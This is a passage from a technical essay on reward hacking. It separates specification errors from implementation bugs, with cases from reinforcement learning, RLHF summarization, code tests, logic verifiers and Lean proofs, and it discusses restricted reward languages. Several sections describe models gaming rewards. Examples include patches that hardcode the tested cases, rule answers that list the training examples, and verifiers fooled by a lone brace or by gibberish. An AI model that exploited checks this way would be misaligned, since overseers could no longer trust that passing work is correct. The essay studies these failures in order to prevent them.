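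*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this happening during training. In one scenario, the agents controlled three ranged units against five melee units. They soon won almost every battle, but later in training their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Someone who tracked only the return would have thought the agents were improving, although the earlier agents were better at the task.

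Here too, the diagnosis depends on the wording of the specification. Dharna and colleagues describe the designers' reward as covering both hit-point and shield damage, so a specification error is the better diagnosis. Samvelyan and colleagues' paper describes a reward for "hit-point damage". If that phrase is read strictly to exclude shields, code that also counted shield damage would have a bug.

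Rewarding only lost health would remove the loop, because health does not recover in the same way. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It matches their goal more closely, but agents that lose every battle always receive −1, so the reward does not indicate which losses came closest to a win.

### Rewards based on people's judgement

A reward learned from human preferences can be wrong, just as a hand-written formula can. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The models mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time on the Reddit posts and 98% on the news articles.

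The researchers had told their labellers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, so copying was an easy way to satisfy these instructions. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries copied much less, but only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate.

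The labellers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, so incomplete instructions can't be the whole explanation. They liked the first three sentences of the original text even better than the copied summaries. The researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied text because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

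Labellers who skimmed were not judging quality as the team wanted. In this kind of training, the labellers are part of the system that produces the reward, so their shortcut resembles an implementation bug, while the missing instruction about copying is a specification error. Adding "penalize copying" to the instructions would fix the specification error but would not stop labellers from skimming.

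Gupta and Joshi describe a study that separates implementation bugs from specification errors more cleanly. Researchers trained models on *rubrics*, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain, and used a language model to judge whether each answer met each item. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited items that the answer did not really satisfy grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, this share showed no such growth. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the answers the model gave before this training on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the checklist more reliably, but meeting the checklist did not make the answers better.

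### Test suites that are too weak

A model trained on programming tasks usually earns its reward by passing tests, so the tests define what counts as correct. If no test covers what a program gets wrong, the program can earn full reward without interfering with the test harness.

Tests that accept wrong solutions are common. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by having a language model write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The first version of the study reported success on 28.6% of the tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey similarly reports that a known-incorrect patch passes on 28.5% of tasks.

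That figure was too high. Rajan later ran each patch alongside the reference fix and compared their behaviour. On three of the 14 supposedly vulnerable tasks, every patch that passed was either the reference fix or equivalent to it. The corrected rate is 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%.

The rate also depends heavily on who attacks and what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference fix | Tasks where it differs on a case that the problem report states |
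|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, because two correct programs can behave differently in cases that nobody specified. The last row is closest to training, where a policy normally can't see the answer. The tests for about one task in ten still accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference on a case in the problem report. One of Rajan's examples is a patch that sets the necessary variables only for the file names that appear in the test.

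Such patches also turn up in training data. The open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 attempts that its developers had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them and found that 19.4% differed from the reference fix on a case described in the problem report. Many differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, but a reviewer model judged 60 of the 873 attempts (6.9%) to be wrong. One loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, and another dropped security checks from a login service. No person reviewed these verdicts, though a second model agreed on 56 of the 60.

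Rajan did not test whether these examples made the model worse. In the earlier study, incomplete tests did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the damage can be small, at least when the policy cannot easily learn which tests are incomplete.

Adding tests strengthens the specification but can also make it reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the bad patches, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the reference fix, so a reward based on them would have penalized correct work.

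A benchmark can still accept wrong solutions after people have carefully repaired it. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the resulting tasks and, for 23 of them, found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Any finite list of tests has this weakness, because a program can pass by storing only the expected answers.

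### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

Models have learned to list the answer for each example instead of writing a logical rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference. In their simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier only checked that an answer gave every listed train the right direction, so "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passed.

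To distinguish the two, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

The models faced 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, or 74%. The larger GPT-5 took it on four of all 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars in place of a property such as colour.

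Models trained without verifiable rewards never took the shortcut, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training was responsible. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that one earned its reward from the original verifier and the other from the check with new names. The first copy's scores on the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

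Whether the original verifier had a bug depends on what counts as its specification. The prompt required a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes. The verifier ignored this requirement, so it had an implementation bug if the prompt is the specification. But researchers in this field commonly judge a rule only by whether it labels the given examples correctly. If that standard is the specification, the verifier implemented it correctly, and the specification was too weak.

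Renaming makes the specification stronger but not complete. An answer that listed a full description of every eastbound train ("a red car followed by two short blue ones, or…") would still pass after renaming if no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, even though it would only be a table of answers. Ruling it out would require another constraint, such as a limit on the rule's length.

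### Why almost every stand-in is hackable

Each of these rewards agreed with its designers' wishes much of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that any simpler stand-in for the true reward can mislead if the policy may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Over the set of all such *stochastic* policies, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one is constant.

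Their cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen, was unhackable as long as the robot simply cleaned a room or didn't. Now let it toss a coin:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic if a coin lands heads | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5, so the pair is hackable.

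The general argument rests on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the *visit count*, the average number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J(π) = the sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A small change to the policy changes the visit counts by amounts d(s, a), which changes the policy's value by the sum of R(s, a) × d(s, a). For any reward that isn't constant, the changes in visit counts that leave the value the same form a flat surface through zero. Changes on one side of this surface raise the value, and changes on the other side lower it.

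The proxy has one such surface and the true reward has another. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and a wedge between them contains changes that raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If all of a policy's probabilities can move a little in either direction, some change to the policy falls inside the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards rise on the same side, and the two rewards then rank all policies identically. A constant reward has no such surface because no change affects it.

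Limiting the robot to definite choices made [1, 1, 0] safe because it ruled out mixed choices such as the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They also show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not guarantee such a proxy, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

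#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show how much harm a hackable proxy can do. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy is [1, 1, 0.99], which undervalues the kitchen by 1%. The pair is hackable, but a change that improves the proxy always lowers the true reward by less than a hundredth of a room, if it lowers it at all, and a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans the whole house. The boat's reward is also hackable, but a boat that maximizes it never finishes the race.

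The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and suggest a version that ignores any loss of true reward below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of a hundredth of a room, the robot's 0.99 proxy would count as safe. To choose a threshold for the boat, someone would first have to decide how much finishing the race is worth.

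## What a restricted specification language prevents

A team can try to avoid implementation bugs by writing its reward in a language that leaves less room for them. In *The Rule of Least Power*, a World Wide Web Consortium finding, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advise using the least powerful language that suits the purpose. The more a language can compute, the harder it is to tell what a program written in it will do without running it. They add that simpler languages are usually easier to secure, but that a language with too little power leads to clumsy workarounds. Mendelsohn later confirmed that the rule was about making information on the Web reusable, not about design in general. Language-theoretic security, a school of computer security, applies a similar idea to input. It advises programmers to define a simple language of acceptable inputs and to reject any other input before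 acting on any part of it.

### What a program can decide about a reward

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can automate about reward code in a general-purpose language. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. "Sometimes pays for a spill" is one of these properties. To see why no algorithm can decide it, take any program P and put it inside a reward:

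```
def reward(run):
    P()
    return 1.0 if run.spilled else 0.0
```

This reward function rewards spills if P eventually stops, and rewards nothing if P runs forever. A checker that could always determine which reward functions reward spills could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, and most reward code is much simpler than the worst case. A tool can also reject every program it can't analyse, but the programs it accepts then form a restricted language.

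If a specification has finitely many states and possible events, a program can search all of them to check whether a reward can ever follow a spill, whether every event has an outcome, and whether two versions of the specification ever give different rewards. The search always ends, but it can take a long time because, for example, a temporal logic formula can turn into a state machine exponentially larger than the formula.

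### One reward written twice

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that fetches coffee and takes it to an office. It earns one point for the delivery, but nothing if it has broken a decoration on the way. A hasty Python version might look like this:

```
carrying = False

def reward(event):
    global carrying
    if event == "coffee":
        carrying = True
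    elif event == "office" and carrying:
        return 1.0
    elif event == "decoration":
        return 0.0
```

This function returns no number when the robot picks up the coffee or walks along an empty corridor. Because nothing sets `carrying` back to false, it keeps giving reward while the robot stands in the office, and the next episode starts as if the robot already had coffee. Breaking a decoration doesn't cancel a later reward. Tests could find all of these bugs, but only if someone thought to try the right runs.

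A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that pays reward as events occur. In its simple form, it has a finite set of states, a starting state, possibly some final states, and two functions. Given the current state and event, one function returns the next state and the other returns a number, the reward. The whole coffee task fits in a table:

| State | Nothing happens | Coffee | Office | Decoration |
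|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Stay, 0 | Go to Carrying, 0 | Stay, 0 | Go to End, 0 |
| Carrying | Stay, 0 | Stay, 0 | Go to End, 1 | Go to End, 0 |

A program checks that the machine handles every case by confirming that all eight cells, one for each pairing of its two states and four events, are filled. In the standard terms, given in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), a state machine is *complete* if every cell has at least one entry and *deterministic* if no cell has more than one. If a machine has both properties, every sequence of events leads to exactly one result.

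The four columns assume that only one event can happen at a time, which is true here because the robot stands on one square. If the three named events could coincide, there would be 2³ = 8 combinations and 16 cells. Someone would then have to decide what reward the robot gets for reaching the office and breaking a decoration in the same step. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine gives no reward in that case.

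Computing a reward always terminates, because it takes a single table lookup. The task may still go on forever, since a robot that does nothing stays in the same state. A program can find that loop and check whether any loop gives a reward. None does here, because the only cell with a reward leads to End. In a machine for the boat race, the same check would find a loop that gives 10 points per target, though a person would have to decide whether that was a fault.

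A program can also compare two versions. Suppose a colleague writes a second machine in which breaking a decoration while empty-handed has no consequences. The program starts both machines together and tries every event on each pair of states it reaches. Each machine has three states, counting End, so there are at most 9 pairs. The search finds that the sequence decoration, coffee, office gives a reward of 0 in the original and 1 in the colleague's version. If it had found no disagreement, the two versions would give the same reward on every possible run, however long.

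These guarantees depend on keeping the machine simple. The general definition in Toro Icarte and colleagues lets each state return any reward function instead of a number. A programmer could therefore put the Python code above into a machine and lose every guarantee. Even the simple form needs a separate program, called the *labelling function*, to detect and report when the robot has reached the coffee.

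A drawback of the restriction is that a reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't express "reward each delivery as long as there have been no more deliveries than orders". If there are never more than 100 unfilled orders, 101 states are enough, but a table of that size is harder to read than a line of Python with a counter. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warn about this kind of workaround.

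### Eight bugs and three verdicts

The table below applies to the simple form of reward machine. "Checkable" means a program can find the bug if the designer has added the necessary information, such as units.

| Bug | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-termination | Excluded by construction | Each payment takes one lookup |
| Missing cases | Excluded by construction | The language can refuse a table with an empty cell |
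| Hidden side effects | Excluded by construction | A cell contains only a next state and a number |
| Execution of submitted text | Excluded by construction | No entry can run text as a program |
| Mixed units | Checkable | A program can refuse to compare metres with centimetres |
| Loose tolerances | Untouched | The tolerance is in the code that reports the event |
| Sign errors | Untouched | −1 is as valid an entry as 1 |
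| Harness trust errors | Untouched | A forged event looks the same as a genuine one |

A reward machine rules out bugs such as the loop that gave an unanswered question the previous response's reward, because a cell can't refer to a leftover variable. But these restrictions apply only to the machine itself. A reward for programming depends on whether the tests passed, so a harness still has to run the submitted program. BenchJack's attacks on test harnesses would work just as well if a reward machine read the harness's final report.

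A plain reward machine contains only bare numbers, so preventing unit errors requires an extra language feature. If a rule rewards a robot for being within 0.5 metres of a door but the sensor reports centimetres, the robot has to come within half a centimetre to get the reward. A language that attaches a unit to every quantity can reject the comparison or convert the units. It can't catch the error if someone has labelled the sensor's centimetres as metres.

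A restricted language with arithmetic could help more with tolerances that are too loose. If a rule allows an answer to be off by one part in ten thousand, a solver could search for a wrong whole number that passes and find that 10,001 is accepted when the correct answer is 10,000. But someone would first have to state that no wrong whole number should pass, and catching sign errors requires the same kind of extra statement.

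### Why a flipped sign is still valid

If a designer types −1 instead of 1 in the only cell of the coffee machine's table that should give a reward, the table is still complete, and evaluating it still terminates and has no side effects. Comparing the table with another version would expose the mistake only if that version had the right sign.

A stricter grammar wouldn't prevent a reversed reward. Any language for rewards and penalties has to allow both 1 and −1, because some other task needs a penalty in the same place. Banning negative numbers only changes the form of the mistake, which becomes 0 for a delivery and 1 for everything else. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how ordinary a reversed reward can be. It turns a machine for "eventually reach X" into a machine for "never reach X" by replacing every reward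 r with 1 − r. This reversal ruins the task if X is the office, but may be exactly what the designer wants if X is a stairwell. Both machines are valid in the language, and only the designer knows which one the task needs.

A program can detect the error once someone adds a second statement, such as "finishing never earns less reward than crashing". In the coffee task, breaking a decoration counts as crashing. The program compares the lowest reward for any run that delivers the coffee with the highest reward for any run that breaks a decoration. In the correct machine, these are 1 and 0. With the flipped sign, they are −1 and 0, so the program reports a violation and gives two runs that demonstrate it. A similar statement about the texts that labellers liked most and least could have exposed OpenAI's 2019 sign flip before training began.

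The check on the second statement can fail even when every sign is what the designer intended. Suppose the designer wants the robot to hurry and subtracts 0.01 points for every step. A delivery after 150 steps then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while breaking a decoration on the first step scores −0.01. The failure reveals a specification error, because a robot that needs more than 101 steps to make a delivery would score higher by breaking something at once.

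If the designer weakens the statement to compare only deliveries and accidents that happen at the same step, the check passes. But it would also pass if the step penalty had the wrong sign and gave the robot 0.01 for every step, because both runs would have the same number of steps and the extra points would cancel. The designer needs another statement to catch that error, such as one saying that a slower delivery never earns more reward than a faster one. It also helps if someone other than the programmer writes these statements, because a programmer who wrote both the code and the statements could repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

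#### Filled cells with the wrong entry

Forcing designers to fill every cell has a similar weakness. A programmer who sees an error about the empty cell for Carrying and Decoration could type "Stay, 0" to get rid of it. The table would then be complete, but the robot could still trample decorations on its way to the office and earn its point.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect of a missing rule. They wrote sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. Deleting the most important rule from one set of eight changed 10.1% of the decisions, or about 12,600, while deleting the least important changed 2.3%. Every combination still led to a decision,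 so a check for empty cells would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the shortened rules with the full set finds every changed decision, but it requires the full set.

### Bugs in the translation to numbers

Using a restricted language can also introduce an implementation bug. Temporal logic doesn't assign the numerical rewards that training needs, so someone has to translate the formula into rewards. If the translation favours a policy that satisfies the formula less often than another policy would, the reward code no longer matches the written specification. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards writing objectives in such languages, so this problem matters in practice.

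Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger forever and never fall down the stairs. An obvious translation gives a reward of 1 point per visit. One policy visits the charger every tenth step without any risk. Another falls at the start half the time and never reaches the charger, but otherwise visits it at every step. The safe policy earns an average of 0.1 points per step and the risky one 0.5, so training selects the risky one, even though it satisfies the specification only half the time. Hahn and colleagues use these figures to explain why the frequency of reward is the wrong thing to maximize here.

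They also found a fault in a 2014 method that other researchers had published and claimed was correct. Their counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must end up staying in one of the other two. It can rest or move, and a move takes it sideways with probability p and otherwise up or down. The right policy is to move once and then rest, which always succeeds.

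The 2014 method, however, rewards the two acceptable corners separately, and training has to use one of the two rewards. Suppose it uses the reward for the sideways corner. A robot that lands in the other acceptable corner then has a reason to move again, which takes it to the forbidden corner with probability p and back to the start otherwise. Its overall chance of success x therefore satisfies

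x = p + (1 − p)² × x, so x = 1/(2 − p)

With p = 0.5, the best policy under this reward fails a third of the time at a task the robot could always complete. The reward for the other corner gives a success rate of 1/(1 + p), which is also two-thirds.

#### A correct translation with a setting to choose

Hahn and colleagues' replacement pays at most once. Each time the robot makes progress that the formula requires it to repeat forever, such as a visit to the charger, a random draw ends the run with a reward of 1. The draw succeeds with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A policy that keeps visiting will eventually collect the reward. A policy that makes k visits and then fails collects it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, so a low ζ pays too generously for temporary success:

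| ζ | Chance that 20 visits followed by failure earn the reward | Average number of visits needed for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.2% | 10,000 |

The best policy is provably correct whenever ζ is above some threshold, which depends on probabilities in the environment that the designer usually doesn't know. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory, but a learning algorithm may still struggle. In one test, one option made constant progress for a while and then failed, while the other eventually succeeded. With a low ζ, the learner estimated the same value for both, and its estimate for the failing option fell to the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

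With a high ζ, the reward arrives very late on average, so training needs long episodes, as noted in the last column of the table. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* and propose a form of shaping to overcome it. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a formula with an ordinary discounted reward and needs a second setting, the weight of the formula relative to that reward. Neither ζ nor this weight appears in the formula, so checking the formula will not reveal a bad value for either.

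#### Translations that cannot exist

For some specifications, no discounted reward is a faithful translation. Alur and colleagues call a translation *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the specification, whatever the environment's probabilities turn out to be. They prove that discounted rewards can't achieve this even for "eventually reach the goal". The reason is that discounting favours a quick gamble over a slow certainty. Here is what three routes are worth if reaching the goal pays 1 point:

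| Route | Chance of ever reaching the goal | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with a 90% chance | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A 1% chance at every step | 100% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| A 0.1% chance at every step | 100% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the second route better than the gamble, as the specification requires, but the third route is still worse than the gamble. However high the discount factor is, a slow enough route will be worse than the gamble.

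Writing the reward in Python wouldn't remove the mismatch, because the proof also covers rewards that depend in any way on the whole history of a run. A designer who writes a discounted reward directly has the same problem but no formula to compare the reward with. So the restricted language doesn't cause the mismatch, and its formula lets someone find and study a specification error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

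Long-run averages work better than discounted sums for this goal. A machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the goal, so the average tends to 1 no matter how long the robot took. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually" and "never", but fails for "again and again, forever" if the machine reads only the event labels. They leave open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states could handle that case.

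*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a reward machine, which has memory, can correctly translate any ω-regular objective into a long-run average reward, but that a reward without memory can't. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a reward without memory, a car that visits once and then stays away earns the same long-run average as a car that never went. A reward machine can tell the two apart by keeping separate states for no visits, one visit and more than one. But even with a correct translation, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such objectives within a bounded amount of training.

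### Rules and models as verifiers

None of these results measures how much a restricted language reduces reward hacking in practice. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of hand-written rules with language models as verifiers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set of problems. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

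The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with different verifiers. In the combined versions, a language model gave a second opinion whenever the rules rejected an answer:

| Verifier | Best average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | None seen |
| Rules, then a small general model | 57.3 | None seen |
| Rules, then the same model after extra training as a verifier | 55.6 | From about step 450 |

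The extra training had made the verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers, yet it was the only one of the three that the policy learned to fool, mostly with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The verifier's reward rose sharply while scores from GPT-4o, the independent judge, kept falling.

The general model was also vulnerable in separate attacks, where empty symbols alone fooled it 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this exploit, so a stronger policy might have hacked the verifier that had the best result in the table.

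Most of the models Huang and colleagues tested were *generative* verifiers, which write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. A *discriminative* verifier, which outputs only the verdict, resisted the attacks much better. This model, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in the six main kinds of attack, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that it has no intermediate text for an attacker to steer, and that training on yes-or-no decisions teaches it to ignore superficial features.

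This is good evidence that rule-based checkers resist false positives better than generative models do, though they produce more false negatives. It is weak evidence for restricted languages, because the checkers are ordinary programs in a general-purpose language. They are precise because they use fixed rules to compare an answer with a known correct one. xVerify is a neural network, and nobody can prove much about what it computes. Its limited output may contribute to its resistance, but a specification language plays no part in it.

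### An exact verifier and its degraded versions

Arunkumar and colleagues used the access rules with 124,416 combinations in an experiment where they could compute the true reward for every response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names the features that caused the decision and no others. Because the rules are finite, a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features.

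The exact reward combines precision P, the share of named features that matter, with recall R, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation names:

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

If three features matter and the model names exactly those, F₁ is 1. If it names eight features that include those three, then P = 3/8, R = 1 and F₁ ≈ 0.55. (The full reward also deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision.)

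They then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the model against each version, while the exact verifier kept score without influencing training. Before training, they also measured each version's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the last column gives two figures, they are from separate runs:

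| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the named features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
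| Has one rule missing | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 (on the training tasks) | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check produced the clearest reward hacking. Adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient, so the model padded its explanations with extra features. In the first run, this verifier's reward ended at 0.940 on new tasks while the true reward fell to 0.667. When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every response earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

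The missing rule did no measurable harm, even though such a gap can change thousands of decisions. The verifier gave many wrong scores but still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training method depends mainly on the ranking. Using the language model as the verifier also did no measurable harm, though this was tested in only one run.

In ten further runs with other software and models, the model again performed worse with the sufficiency check than with the exact reward, and the difference was clear in seven. The gap was much smaller than in the original set-up (0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218), and the researchers could not explain why. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

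The exact reward itself also has limits. The researchers tested the trained models on real access policies, some from Cedar, a language designed to make rules easy to analyse. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest F₁, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. The program computed F₁ correctly, but on these policies the formula gave higher scores to explanations that named nearly everything.

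The restricted form of the rules made the experiment possible, since nobody could compute an exact reward for explanations of arbitrary programs. But the exact verifier and the sufficiency check used the same restricted rules and differed in what they rewarded, and one improved the model while the other made it worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the language prevented any hacking, and neither does the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

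Robie (2006) made a related objection to the rule of least power when it first appeared. He agreed with its goals, including simplicity, predictability and security, but argued that some weak languages merely happen to have these virtues, while others are complex, hard to read and dangerous. To isolate the language's effect, researchers would have to give the same written specification to programmers using Python and programmers using a restricted language, train the same model on both sets of rewards, and count the bugs and exploits in each.

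## What a restricted specification language cannot prevent

No rule about reward machines would have caught the coffee robot's flipped sign, because the same table could be correct for another task. This reasoning applies to specification errors in general, in any language, however strict. Some restrictions do exclude particular errors, but each relies on something that only the designer can supply.

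### One text, two intents

The rules of a specification language determine which texts are legal and what each legal text computes. A checker for the language receives a text, perhaps together with a model of the environment, and accepts or rejects it. Suppose that two designers submit the same text for the boat race:

"The boat earns 10 points for each target it hits."

Two designers might write the same specification, which rewards a boat for its score. It is correct for the designer building an opponent for an arcade mode in which the highest score wins, but wrong for the one who wants a boat that finishes the race. The checker receives identical text from both, so it must return the same result for both, and that result will be wrong in one case. Adding a rule to the language doesn't help, because the new rule can also examine only the text.

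Let V(t) be the checker's verdict on a text t, and let C(t, i) be the correct verdict when the designer's intent is i. If C(t, i₁) and C(t, i₂) differ, V(t) can't equal both, because the checker doesn't take the intent as an input. Similarly, the definition of hackability failed to separate the two houses with the proxy [1, 0, 0] because it doesn't take the written specification as an input.

The argument still allows two safeguards. A designer can write down part of the intent as a second text, which a program can compare with the first, as with the statement that exposed the flipped sign. A language can also ban a kind of reward that none of its users would want.

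### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Formal mathematics is a hard test for this argument, because few specifications get such thorough checking. Mathematicians write statements and proofs in the language Lean, which can express far more than a reward machine can. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step. A model rewarded for proofs is unlikely to get a false step past the kernel, but the kernel only checks that the proof fits the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem.

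Paul Erdős left hundreds of open mathematical problems, and AI systems have solved some of them in Lean. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system proved an easier version of Problem 124 without human help. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition it follows from a known result. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems would first have to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

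Baez, a mathematical physicist, notes that Aristotle also found a trivial proof of Problem 480 by exploiting an error in its formal statement. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the statement mistakenly required the variable m, instead of n, to be nonzero.

Sometimes the original wording has no single correct translation. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which can mean several things. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remains open. Lean can express all three readings precisely, so writing the problem in Lean doesn't settle which one Erdős meant.

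Such errors are common when a machine writes the formal statement as well as the proof. In *From 67% to 97%*, the GitHub user igorrivin (2026) tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis book. Lean accepted complete proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problems. So for at least 30% of the problems, Aristotle gave a valid proof of the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi mention a training method that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

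These mistranslations are specification errors if the Lean statement is the written specification. If the English problem is the written specification, the Lean statement is part of the reward code and the mistranslations are implementation bugs. Lean's rules didn't prevent them under either description.

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a benchmark of open Erdős problems that models couldn't pass this way. Their checker accepts a proof only if its theorem is identical to a trusted copy, so a model can't substitute an easier one. The trusted copies still needed human judgement. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, reviewed all 18 statements that the team had translated automatically. Where a problem covered several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit".

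### An audit of formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for misstated problems in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems, counting copies separately. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person still has to check, and some concern the same problem in different versions. For 398 findings, a program proved that something was wrong.

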